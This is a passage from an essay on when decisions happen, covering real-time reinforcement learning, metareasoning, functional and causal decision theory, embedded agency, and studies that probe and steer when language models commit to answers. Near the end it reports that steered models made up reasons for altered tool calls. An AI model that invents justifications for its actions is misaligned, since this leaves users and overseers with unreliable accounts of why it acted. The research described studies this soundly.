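The sum runs over the actions a. In π, s is the state the agent observed before it computed its action, while in p, s is the state in which the action takes effect. Using one letter for both assumes that nothing changed while the agent was computing. Zhao (2020), in *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning*, calls this the "implicit pause-able environment assumption" and notes that it seems wrong when, for example, an agent plans with a complex model.

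The assumption that the world waits while an agent thinks is true of chess without a clock. Programmers can make it true of a simulated robot by pausing the simulation, and nearly true of a real robot by giving it a policy that takes very little time to compute. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, regard these as tricks and propose a model that doesn't need them.

### Choosing for a state that hasn't happened yet

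In Ramstedt and Pal's model, the agent has exactly one time step to choose. During that step, the environment moves from s to s′ under the action a, which the agent chose in the step before. Meanwhile, the agent computes its next action, a′. State and action therefore advance together:

P(s′, a′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) × π(a′ | s, a)

The new action takes effect one step later, so it does not affect s′ or the reward for this step. The policy must also take a as an input, because the action already under way helps determine where the agent will be when the new one takes effect.

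Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second when its controller detects an obstacle 30 metres ahead. The controller needs a tenth of a second to choose a command. When the command takes effect, the obstacle will be 28 metres away if the car has held its speed, or slightly more if it was already braking. The best command is the one that suits this later position. If the controller needs a whole second, the car may be only 10 metres from the obstacle by then, and a pedestrian may have stepped into the road. With a longer delay, the agent has to predict further ahead and include the effects of everything it does in the meantime.

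Ramstedt and Pal prove that the real-time model becomes an ordinary Markov decision process when the state includes the action in progress. The resulting process is equivalent to one with a constant one-step delay. So the standard model can represent an agent that takes time to choose, but only if the state includes part of what the agent is doing.

The delay also makes learning harder. Soft Actor-Critic, then a leading algorithm for controlling simulated robots, did worse in real time than in environments that paused. Ramstedt and Pal designed an algorithm for the delay, and it beat Soft Actor-Critic in real time on these robots and on a simulated driving task with pedestrians. In four of six robot tasks, it beat Soft Actor-Critic even when only Soft Actor-Critic had pauses. They suspect this was because their algorithm used a single network both to choose actions and to evaluate states,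 so that result is weak evidence about timing.

### Many computations at once

Large neural networks can take far longer than one step to compute an action. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent with an ideal one that acts perfectly at every step. It divides the reward the agent loses into three parts: the loss from still learning, the loss from doing nothing useful while it computes, and the loss from acting late.

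Suppose a game runs at 60 frames a second and a network takes half a second to compute an action. An agent that computes one action at a time acts on only one frame in 30. On the other 29, the game uses a default action, such as pressing no button. More training doesn't make up for these missed frames. But if the agent runs 30 copies of the network and starts each one a frame after the last, an action arrives on every frame. If the copies all started together, they would all finish together and 29 of the 30 actions would be wasted.

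The agent still bases each action on a frame that is half a second old. How much this matters depends on how predictable the game is. In the worst case, the loss from delay grows with 1 − pᵈ, where d is the delay in frames and p is the probability of the likeliest next state in the least predictable situation. With a delay of 30 frames, 1 − pᵈ is 0 if p is 1, 0.26 if p is 0.99 and 0.96 if p is 0.9.

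Riemer and colleagues tested the method on games running at normal speed. In Tetris, agents that computed one action at a time did no better than random play once their networks had a million parameters (adjustable numbers). Staggered agents did much better, even with about a billion parameters. In *Pokémon Blue*, which waits for the player, agents with 100 million parameters won battles and caught wild Pokémon faster when they both acted and learned in parallel. Large staggered networks beat human players at the Atari game Krull, which is fairly predictable, despite the delay, but struggled to match human players at Boxing, where the opponent is erratic.

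A staggered agent has 30 computations under way at any moment, each based on a different frame, so it has no single train of thought. But each computation still ends in an action at a definite time, and the hardware and the network's size determine how long it takes.

### Learning how long to plan

In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose how long to deliberate. A fast network produces a move almost immediately, and a slower search improves on it by simulating possible continuations. A small extra network, the gate, takes the game state as input and selects whether to plan for one, two, three or four frames. If it selects four, the agent plays three quick moves while the search runs, then plays the move the search found. The search takes the quick moves into account, so it plans for the position the agent will be in after them.

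They used this method in Pac-Man, Snake and a real-time version of Tetris. In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board stays the same while a player thinks, but the player's clock runs down, so the gate determines how much of that time to use.

| Game | Best fixed planning time | Planning time chosen by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (points) | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris (points) | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake (points) | 14.91 | 16.54 |
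| Speed Hex (average result) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go (average result) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, the search always ran 32 simulations per frame, however long the agent planned. The gate therefore did better by choosing when to plan for longer, not by using more computation overall.

Muppidi and colleagues sum up the agent's strategy as planning deeply when the state is dangerous or constrained, which fits its play in Tetris and Snake but not in Pac-Man. In Tetris, it reacted at once on a nearly empty board and usually planned for longer on a crowded one. In Snake, it planned for longer when it had few safe moves. In Pac-Man, it planned longest when the nearest ghost was far away and reacted at once when a ghost was close. Danger makes a good move more valuable, but it can also make a delay more harmful, and the second effect seems to have been stronger in Pac-Man.

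The method needs a perfect simulator, which few agents outside games have. But on real hardware, with the game running on one processor and the search on another, its scores at nine frames a second stayed close to those in simulation.

### When is another thought worth having?

The simplest case has a fixed price for thinking. Suppose that after n steps of thought, the action an agent would choose is worth 10 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), and that each step costs 1:

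| Steps of thought | Value of the action | Cost of thinking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 3 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 4 | 5.375 |

The agent should stop after three steps, because the fourth would improve the action by only 0.625, less than the 1 lost by taking another step. If the loss per step were 2, it should stop after two steps, and if the loss were more than 5, it should act without thinking.

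Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald generalised this idea in 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for computing. An agent should stop computing and act when no computation has a positive value. It can't know in advance what it will conclude, but it may know how much a certain kind of thinking usually helps.

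Thinking can also be worthless even if the delay does no harm. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists two cases in which computing is pointless: when the delay loses more than the computing gains, and when the result can't make a difference. The woman with the job offer is 80 per cent confident that the firm will prosper, so accepting scores 84 and declining 60. Suppose another evening's thought would leave her either 70 or 90 per cent confident. She would accept either way, so the evening's thought is worth nothing. But suppose it has a two-thirds chance of making her certain that the firm will prosper and a one-third chance of lowering her confidence to 40 per cent. In the second case she would decline, and score 60 instead of 52. The evening's thought is then worth a third of 8, or about 2.7, and she should take the evening to think only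 if she would lose less than that by waiting.

Her possible later levels of confidence average 80 per cent in both cases, as they should. If she expected further thought to make her less confident on average, she should already be less confident now.

The best sequence of computations is usually too hard to find. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that perfect reasoning about what to compute is often likely to do worse than none, because it uses more resources than it saves. Programs therefore tend to look only one computation ahead. This can work very well. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, reports that Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello searched thirteen times more efficiently than the standard method. But a program that looks only one computation ahead can also stop too early. If one phone call could lower the woman's confidence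 no further than 60 per cent, and a second could lower it to 40, the first looks worthless by itself, although making both might be worthwhile.

### Deciding how to decide

An agent that wants to stop thinking at the best point has to work out the table above, and that takes time too. If this lowers its payoff by 2, the agent ends up with 5.75 − 2 = 3.75, less than the 5.5 it would get by always thinking for two steps without working out the table. So perhaps the agent should first consider whether the table is worth working out, but that also takes time, and so on.

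Savage, whose axioms underlie the standard model of decisions, suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act to decide on would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could choose an amount now, choose a method for deciding on the amount, or think about how to choose a method. A theorist can always add another level. Ryle had similarly argued that if people could deliberate intelligently only by first deliberating about how to deliberate, they could never begin.

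In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the last level often takes so little effort that it can be ignored. His example was a programmer who spends ten minutes with a pencil working out whether to run an exact calculation or a quicker approximation that takes hours of computer time. Icard agrees about the programmer but points out that Hacking hasn't explained when it is safe to ignore the effort.

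Icard himself suggests a simple monitor that always runs in the background and outputs either "think" or "act". It works more like a reflex than deliberation, so it needs no earlier deliberation to start it. After each stretch of thought, it runs again. The agent can still think about how to think, at as many levels as it likes, but only while the monitor's output is "think".

Icard tested a related idea on randomly generated decision problems. Simulated agents drew samples from a model of the world before choosing, and lost points for each sample. Among agents that always drew the same number of samples, the best averaged 67.4 points. An agent that used a crude rule to draw more samples when the deduction per sample was smaller averaged 68.5, even though Icard deducted an extra sample's worth of points for using the rule. The advantage is small, but it shows that deciding how much to think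 can improve an agent's score even after a deduction for making that decision.

Muppidi and colleagues' gate is a similar, working device. Running it once takes far less time than a search because its designers did the time-consuming part beforehand, in training. Buridan's principle applies to both devices, so a monitor whose output depends on a continuous quantity could itself take too long in a borderline case. A monitor also controls only when deliberation ends, and the action depends on what the agent has worked out by then.

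A monitor that takes little computation explains how an agent can stop thinking, but not what makes it rational to stop. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin proposes, roughly, that someone may rationally stop once more thought about how to decide is no longer clearly better than taking one of the available acts.

Other theorists have tried to define the best choice for the endless series of problems at once. Thorstad objects that solving each further level takes much more effort and soon adds little, so the complete series hardly resembles any problem real people face.

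A more popular answer comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who called behaviour rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Suppose someone looking for a hotel sensibly decides to book the first room that costs under 150 dollars and is within five miles of her conference. She rejects an excellent room for 100 dollars because it is six miles away, and books a mediocre one for nearly 150. On Simon's view, her booking was rational because her method was. Thorstad prefers to assess the method and the booking separately, so that someone can use a good method and still choose badly. This seems right, and it means that showing she was right to stop searching doesn't show that she booked the right room.

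Icard concludes that people can't always consult decision theory to find out what to do, because consulting it is a form of deliberation and sometimes, according to the theory, they should act without deliberating. For example, a driver speeding towards a fork should take one of the roads at once. A theorist can confirm this afterwards, and an engineer can build a car that chooses at once, but the driver has no time to check.

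## Can one decision be made in several places at once?

An engineer can install the same program in a thousand robots. Suppose two identical robots run it on the same inputs and both turn left. The turns are two physical events in different places. But unless one robot malfunctioned, neither could have turned right while the other turned left, so there was arguably only one decision. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that whether a robot should act as if it controls both bodies depends on where we draw its boundary.

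Functionalists, who think that a mind is whatever has the right organisation, do not have to count the robots' decisions as one. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* notes that a functionalist can deny that two systems with matching histories think the same thoughts, because what a thought is about may depend on its surroundings. For example, each robot's decision to turn left is about its own left.

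The count matters because it can affect what each robot should do. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an agent and her psychological twin, who reason in exactly the same way. They sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

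These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor. A causal theorist defects, since that pays 1,000 dollars more whatever the twin does. Both twins reason this way, and each gets 1,000 dollars. But if the twins are making a single decision, only the top left and bottom right cells are possible, and cooperating is better.

### Choosing an output

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argues for treating the two acts together, beginning with an example of two calculators. One in Mongolia and one on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 but can't work out which. She gives each display an even chance of showing the first number, yet she is nearly certain that the displays will agree. Knowing the complete physical state of both calculators wouldn't change these beliefs if she still couldn't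 do the multiplication, so she could still learn what the one on Neptune will display by looking at the one in Mongolia.

Yudkowsky concludes that a diagram of the situation needs an extra node for the result of the computation, with arrows to both calculators' displays. The node is there because the observer doesn't know the result, and he doesn't claim that numbers physically affect the calculators.

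Yudkowsky treats an agent's decision as the output of a computation too. A timeless agent considers which output of the computation it is running would have the best results, counting every place where that computation runs, and returns it. Functional decision theory, which he later developed with Nate Soares, keeps this idea.

Evidential theorists also cooperate with a twin, but they disagree with functional theorists when a correlation doesn't come from a shared computation. In the earlier example of a gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, smoking is evidence of having the gene, so evidential theory seems to advise against it. A functional theorist smokes, because the gene doesn't compute her decision. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats functional theory as causal theory with two changes: the agent chooses a rule instead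 of an act, and the causes that count are logical rather than physical.

### Seven o'clock, eight o'clock or never

In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent is Andy, whose mind runs on a computer and can be copied exactly. At seven in the morning, the predictor copies Andy and runs the copy in a simulated room. If the copy takes one box, the predictor puts the million in the opaque box. At eight, Andy chooses and, barring a hardware fault, does what the copy did.

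One could say that the choice happened in the simulation, since the simulation determined whether the box was filled. But Andy goes through the same reasoning at eight as the copy did earlier, and he can't tell from it which of the two he is. This uncertainty could lead even a causal theorist to take one box. Suppose Andy thinks he is the copy with probability q, and cares how much money the Andy at eight will get. If he is the copy, taking one box causes the Andy at eight to get $1,000,000 more. If he isn't, it causes him to get $1,000 less. Taking one box is then better whenever q is above about one in a thousand. This argument works only if the simulation is so detailed that Andy can't rule out being in it. Yudkowsky's theory requires less, because it also applies if the predictor runs a different computation whose output is sure to match Andy's.

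The third answer is that the choice has no date. Before acting, an agent asks what will happen if she chooses c in problem x. Afterwards, she asks what would have happened if she had chosen c. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), both questions amount to "What if f(x) = c?", where f is her decision function. The value of f(x), like the product of 678 and 987, does not belong to eight o'clock or any other time.

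That is true of f(x), but deciding seems to be something else. If a power cut had stopped Andy's computer at 7:59, f(x) would still have had the same value, but Andy would not have decided anything at eight. The computation runs at two different times, and each run is an event that somebody could interrupt. Timeless decision theory changes what the agent evaluates during those runs, but doesn't specify when in each run the agent decides.

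### Which computation, and what if it came out differently?

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), doubts that there is a fact about which computation a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the calculator computes the negative of each answer. If it marks positive numbers there, the two machines run the same algorithm in different notation. Nothing inside the calculator settles which of these is true, so whether a predictor has run Andy's algorithm may also depend on how someone interprets the symbols.

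A defender can say that the label doesn't matter, because you can infer either display from the other however you read the sign. But you can also infer something about a smoker's choice from a gene, and functional theorists want to ignore that correlation. They therefore need a line between computing someone's choice and merely being correlated with it. MacAskill objects that a tiny physical change could move a process across that line and reverse the theory's advice. Demski replies in a comment that other theories also have trouble with agents who are physical programs, and that functional theory is at least an attempt to address the problem.

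Many predictors would not count as running the agent's algorithm, wherever the line is drawn. A predictor who knew only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both could still do better than chance. Functional decision theory then seems to recommend taking both boxes, which MacAskill thinks removes much of the reason for adopting it. Demski suggested that its defenders could accept this.

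It is also unclear what it means to suppose a different output. A program's output on a given input is a matter of logic, so supposing a different one is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. MacAskill thinks that a world with different arithmetic would have different physics, and perhaps no atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and call this their theory's main drawback compared with causal theory. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible, and that people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them. These examples show that such reasoning is possible while the answer is unknown, but not which other facts a programmer should change along with the output.

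Yudkowsky argues that causal theorists are worse off, because they calculate that taking both boxes is better by imagining Andy and his copy getting different results from the same computation, which they know can't happen. But a causal theorist can use one of David Lewis's small miracles. If a stray event in Andy's circuits just before eight makes him take the other option, he is no longer running the program correctly, so there is no contradiction. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) likewise denies that causal theory ever requires supposing that the initial conditions determine one act and the agent does another. The miracle must come after the copying, since a different Andy at seven would have meant a different copy.

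### Who controls the copy?

Causal theorists also deny that Andy at eight has any control over what his copy did. Benjamin Levinstein and Soares answer, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, that an agent controls her own algorithm and therefore her twin's, since the two are the same. By this reasoning the twin controls her just as much. A causal theorist can reply that this is not ordinary control, which runs in one direction, as from a driver to a car. Schwarz still holds, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that taking both boxes is rational.

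Yudkowsky prefers to say that a decision determines the outcome, including the part that is already in place, rather than changes it. Nothing Andy does at eight can change what is in the box, but he can't change his own decision either, because it only ever has one value. Yudkowsky's wording is consistent, but a causal theorist can accept it and still ask which things Andy's act causes.

MacAskill would keep causal decision theory and assess people separately from their acts, just as other causal theorists assess the disposition to take one box separately from the act of taking it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse and suggests that functional theorists are really offering a theory of commitment.

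A great deal can depend on this, as in MacAskill's example of a woman facing two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs 100 dollars. A long-dead predictor simulated her, and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. According to MacAskill, functional theory implies that the woman should take Left even though she can see the bomb in it, because if her algorithm output "Left", the simulation would have done so too, and there would be no bomb.

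Demski replies by assessing the agent's policy from before she saw anything. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for her as losing a billion dollars. A policy of taking Left then costs her a billion dollars in one case out of 10²⁴, an average of far less than a cent, while a policy of taking Right costs her 100 dollars almost every time. This is updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever her earlier self would have committed her to. It can be sensible in milder cases. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. She loses nothing if she shows a low card. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, she loses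 only 25 cents each time.

A later commenter on MacAskill's essay asks what the simulated woman saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she and the real woman ran the same program on different inputs, so their computations were different. A single policy can then be to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, and the real woman pays 100 dollars and lives. If the simulated woman also saw a bomb, the inputs match and the advice is still to take Left and burn. Updateless theory is also limited because it requires the earlier self to have foreseen every situation. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a realistic agent can do this, since it must be able to think of new possibilities.

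### An agent inside its world

A predictor can copy Andy because he is a physical object. Many formal models leave this out. One example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that its designer meant as a gold standard for artificial general intelligence. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it believes that it interacts with its environment from outside and that nothing there can overwrite its policy. Yudkowsky responds to this way of thinking with the example of dropping an anvil on one's own head, which would damage the physical object that does the thinking.

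An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the agent's environment as a computation that also simulates the agent, so each step of the agent's computing is a change in the environment's state. While a robot works out a route, it drains its battery, warms the air and writes to a memory that another program might read. Its designer counts only one of these changes as the act, but a predictor that reads the memory can respond to the others, so this robot has no clear boundary between computing and acting.

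Decision theorists normally treat the outcome as a function of the act, and this assumes such a boundary. Demski and Garrabrant show what can go wrong without one. A program can take either 5 dollars or 10, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and searches for proofs about what each act would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the 5 brings more than taking the 10, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the sentence "if the program takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

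1. If P is provable and the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, and the program doesn't take the 10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the program can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a sentence is true if provable, one can prove the sentence itself. So P is provable, and the program takes the 5.

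Making the program slightly unsure of its own behaviour often doesn't help. It may believe that it would take the other option only if a cosmic ray had damaged it, and so expect that option to go badly. Occasionally forcing it to try each option at random works better, but can still mislead it. For example, a security guard who steals once at random may escape punishment, but one whose policy is to steal never gets hired, because the interviewer can tell. People have no trouble taking the 10 dollars, but Demski and Garrabrant think nobody yet understands how.

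### Evidence from acts not yet done

An embedded agent can also form beliefs about its own future acts. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents predict their own behaviour together with the rest of the world, so they reason as evidential decision theorists do. But an evidential agent that acts more than once must decide which of its acts to count as evidence.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, find two natural answers. In their model, an agent alternates between acting and observing, and a hidden state can influence both its acts and its observations. The theories differ in the probability they use for the next observation e:

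- Action-evidential: P(e | past, next act)
- Policy-evidential: P(e | past, next act, later acts under the policy)
- Causal: P(e | past, do(next act))

Here "do" means treating the act as if someone had set it from outside, so that it gives no evidence about the hidden state. A causal theorist could also treat all the later acts this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the probability of the next observation, since later acts can't cause it and acts set from outside aren't evidence about it. So causal theory extends to sequences in only one way.

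In their example, an agent has a 0.5 chance of being infected with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Seeing a doctor cures him but lowers his utility by 4. Illness lowers it by 10, and petting a kitten raises it by 1. If he stays at home, he will meet a kitten if he is healthy. If he is infected, he falls ill at once with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten before falling ill. Infected people pet the kitten 80 per cent of the time and healthy people 20 per cent.

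| Theory | Stay at home | See the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | −4.3 | −4 | Doctor |
| Policy-evidential | −3.5 | −4 | Home |
| Causal | −4.4 | −4 | Doctor |

Neither evidential agent would pet a kitten, because petting one would be bad news about his health. The action-evidential agent doesn't treat his refusal as evidence that he is healthy until he meets a kitten. Before then he estimates a 0.4 chance of falling ill at once, so he goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential agent already treats the fact that he would refuse as evidence that he is healthy. He estimates the chance at 10/31, or about 0.32, so he stays at home. Everitt and colleagues describe the difference as one between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am".

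The figure of −3.5 depends on a detail of the model. An agent who falls ill at once still makes a second choice, which has no effect, and is equally likely to say yes or no. His policy is to say no, so conditioning on it halves the weight of the cases in which he falls ill at once. If agents who fell ill at once made no second choice, staying at home would score −5.1 and he too would see the doctor. The intended result follows more simply from the story itself. If four in five of those who would refuse a kitten are healthy, his chance of infection is 0.2, and staying at home scores −2.

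Causal theory has one sequential version, but its advice still depends on when the agent acts. In another of their examples, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can first pay 300,000 dollars for a contract that fines him 2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent signs if he can do so before the prediction, because he then expects 700,000 dollars instead of 501,000, but he wouldn't sign after it. The evidential agents never sign, since they expect to take one box anyway and get 990,000.

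None of the three theories deals fully with the two robots. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their agents don't model themselves as part of the environment, and that their causal diagrams leave out the logical link between an agent and a copy running the same code.

### One act each

These theories all assume an agent that lasts from one act to the next. An alternative is to treat "actor-moments" as basic. Each actor-moment has one opportunity to act, and then it is over. A robot that learns for an hour is then a series of actor-moments, each producing the next. Updating its memory is a mild form of self-modification, and self-modification is a way of building a successor. Likewise, when the woman with the job offer makes up her mind on Wednesday night, she produces a successor who will probably send the email.

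On this view, Andy and his copy are similar actor-moments at different places in history, and so are Andy at eight and Andy at nine. For people and animals, it is usually simpler to talk about a lasting agent, because evolution has favoured creatures that stay much the same from one moment to the next. Talking about actor-moments is more useful for programs, which others can copy, pause or edit between steps.

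Nobody has settled how long a moment lasts, though it seems sensible to let its length depend on the algorithm. For the two robots, a moment could be one tick of the processor, but a single tick may only move a number from one part of memory to another, which is hardly a choice. It could also be the whole time from reading the sensors to turning the wheels, but then the robot changes its world many times within the moment, and a predictor reading its memory could respond before the moment ends.

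## When does a language model commit to an answer or an action?

For a language model, one natural way to define a moment is as the time it takes to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token it could add. A program picks one, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text.

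Reasoning models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace can run to thousands of tokens, and the model can use it as scratch paper because each token becomes part of the input for the next. For a yes-or-no question, the answer is a single token at the end. The text contains no answer until the model produces that token, and the program never goes back to change it.

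A language model may sometimes commit to an answer at the instant it samples a token. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 just before the last token, a random draw settles the answer. But if that probability is 0.999, the draw will almost certainly produce "yes", because the answer was settled earlier.

Rerunning a model doesn't reveal when it committed to an answer or an action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that if the program always picks the most probable token, a model restarted from any point in its own trace will write the same ending again. This repetition follows from determinism and doesn't show that the model had committed by that point, just as determinism wouldn't mean that the woman with the job offer decided a thousand years ago.

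### Reading a choice before the reasoning

While a model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict something from these activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a user's request and a list of software tools, and either called a tool or didn't.

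The probes predicted this choice from activations just before the first token of reasoning. They scored above 0.9 for both models on two sets of test questions, and above 0.95 in three of the four pairings of model and test set. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random case that ended in a tool call above a random case that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions got worse about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, then improved until they were almost perfect at the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

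Someone can accurately predict a choice before it is made, though. The woman's friend could predict on Monday that she would take the job. If a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, a probe might predict the model's choice just by detecting that the tool doesn't fit the request, since the choice usually follows from that.

Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tried to change the choice by steering, which means altering the activations while the model runs. They averaged the activations before tool calls, subtracted the average before other responses, and called the difference v. They then replaced the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and direction of the push. Their summary says that steering flipped between 7 and 79 per cent of choices. With reasoning switched on and the strongest push, the rates were:

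| Model and test set | Tool call to no call | No call to tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Each rate comes from 100 examples. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the models' choices. The models often made up reasons for the new choice. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. When steered, it reasoned that the user might want the volume function and set the volume to 100.

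The direction clearly affects the choice. But Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout the reasoning, so they may have influenced the later reasoning instead of overturning an earlier decision. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned than when it answered at once, which suggests that the reasoning plays some part in the choice.

### Stopping the model to ask

Researchers can also cut the reasoning short and see what the model would answer. Zhang and colleagues did this without making the model write anything. At each token, they computed the probability that it would continue with a "yes" verdict and the probability that it would continue with a "no" verdict, and took the difference of the logarithms:

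δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

Suppose that halfway through, the next piece of text has a probability of 0.03 of being a "yes" verdict and 0.003 of being a "no" verdict. Then δ is 2.3, and "yes" has 91 per cent of their combined probability. Zhang and colleagues counted the model as committed from the first token at which δ was at least 2 in favour of its eventual answer, which is at least 88 per cent of the combined probability, provided that the favoured answer did not change before the answer became readable.

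Qwen3-4B-Instruct was told to write a few lines before answering simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. In three versions of this parity task, a reader could tell the answer after 41 to 54 tokens, and the model had committed to it 17 to 20 tokens earlier. When the question was which of two sums was larger, the model committed 31 tokens before a reader could tell the answer, almost at the start of the response. It got 16 per cent of these comparisons wrong, and in eight wrong responses it had committed to the wrong answer in advance. So δ tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct.

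In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence that raises this confidence most.

Every trace has a largest rise, and therefore a boundary by this definition, so the evidence is how sharp the rise is. In gpt-oss-20b, it was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning improved the answer and raised the model's confidence in it by at least 0.5, which may explain part of this sharpness. The boundary came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through Gemma's traces and 43 to 68 per cent through those of gpt-oss-20b.

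They then trained a probe to detect the boundary as the model reasoned, and stopped the model there. In the best cases, this shortened the typical trace by 55 per cent. For gpt-oss-20b, the reduction ranged from 6 to 35 per cent. On the logic puzzles, stopping early saved 6 per cent of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 97 to 86 per cent.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied actions instead of answers. Their agent, also gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Before each move it wrote a reasoning trace, typically about 1,500 tokens long. The researchers made it choose between left, right, up and down at up to 80 points in each trace. They counted it as committed from the point after which its preferred move never changed.

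In 1,276 decisions, the agent's preferred move changed six times on average, and the last change typically came 49 per cent of the way through. Okcu and colleagues also looked for the sentence in which the agent stated its choice, meaning a conclusion that named the eventual move and after which the agent mentioned no other move. Of the 1,276 decisions, 753 contained such a sentence. In all but one of these, the preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens earlier.

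Unlike Scalena and colleagues, they found that the preference settled gradually. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. Even when that probability was above 0.9, the preferred move still had a 9 per cent chance of changing.

### Several times on one trace

Suppose a user asks a model whether to take an umbrella to a picnic. The model can call a weather tool or answer without one. It reasons for 700 tokens and then calls the tool. Every 100 tokens, a researcher stops a copy of the model and makes it choose, with these invented results:

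| Tokens of reasoning | Probability of calling the tool |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 0.93 |
| 600 | 0.97 |

Suppose a model is reasoning about whether to look up a forecast with a tool, and a probe predicts the tool call before the reasoning starts. By that measure, the choice is present at token 0, although a model forced to choose then would probably have answered without the tool. Okcu and colleagues would date the commitment to token 300, when the preferred option changes for the last time. Scalena and colleagues would put the boundary at token 400, where confidence rises most. At token 500, confidence first passes the 88 per cent that Zhang and colleagues require. At token 600, the model writes that it will look up the forecast, and the tool call begins after token 700.

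All these times can be correct, because they mark different events. Several of them can be identified only in hindsight. At token 100, the model already prefers the tool, but nobody reading the trace at that point could tell that it would change back. Hobbes defined the will as the last appetite before the act, which can also be identified only in hindsight.

### Is a readable answer a decided one?

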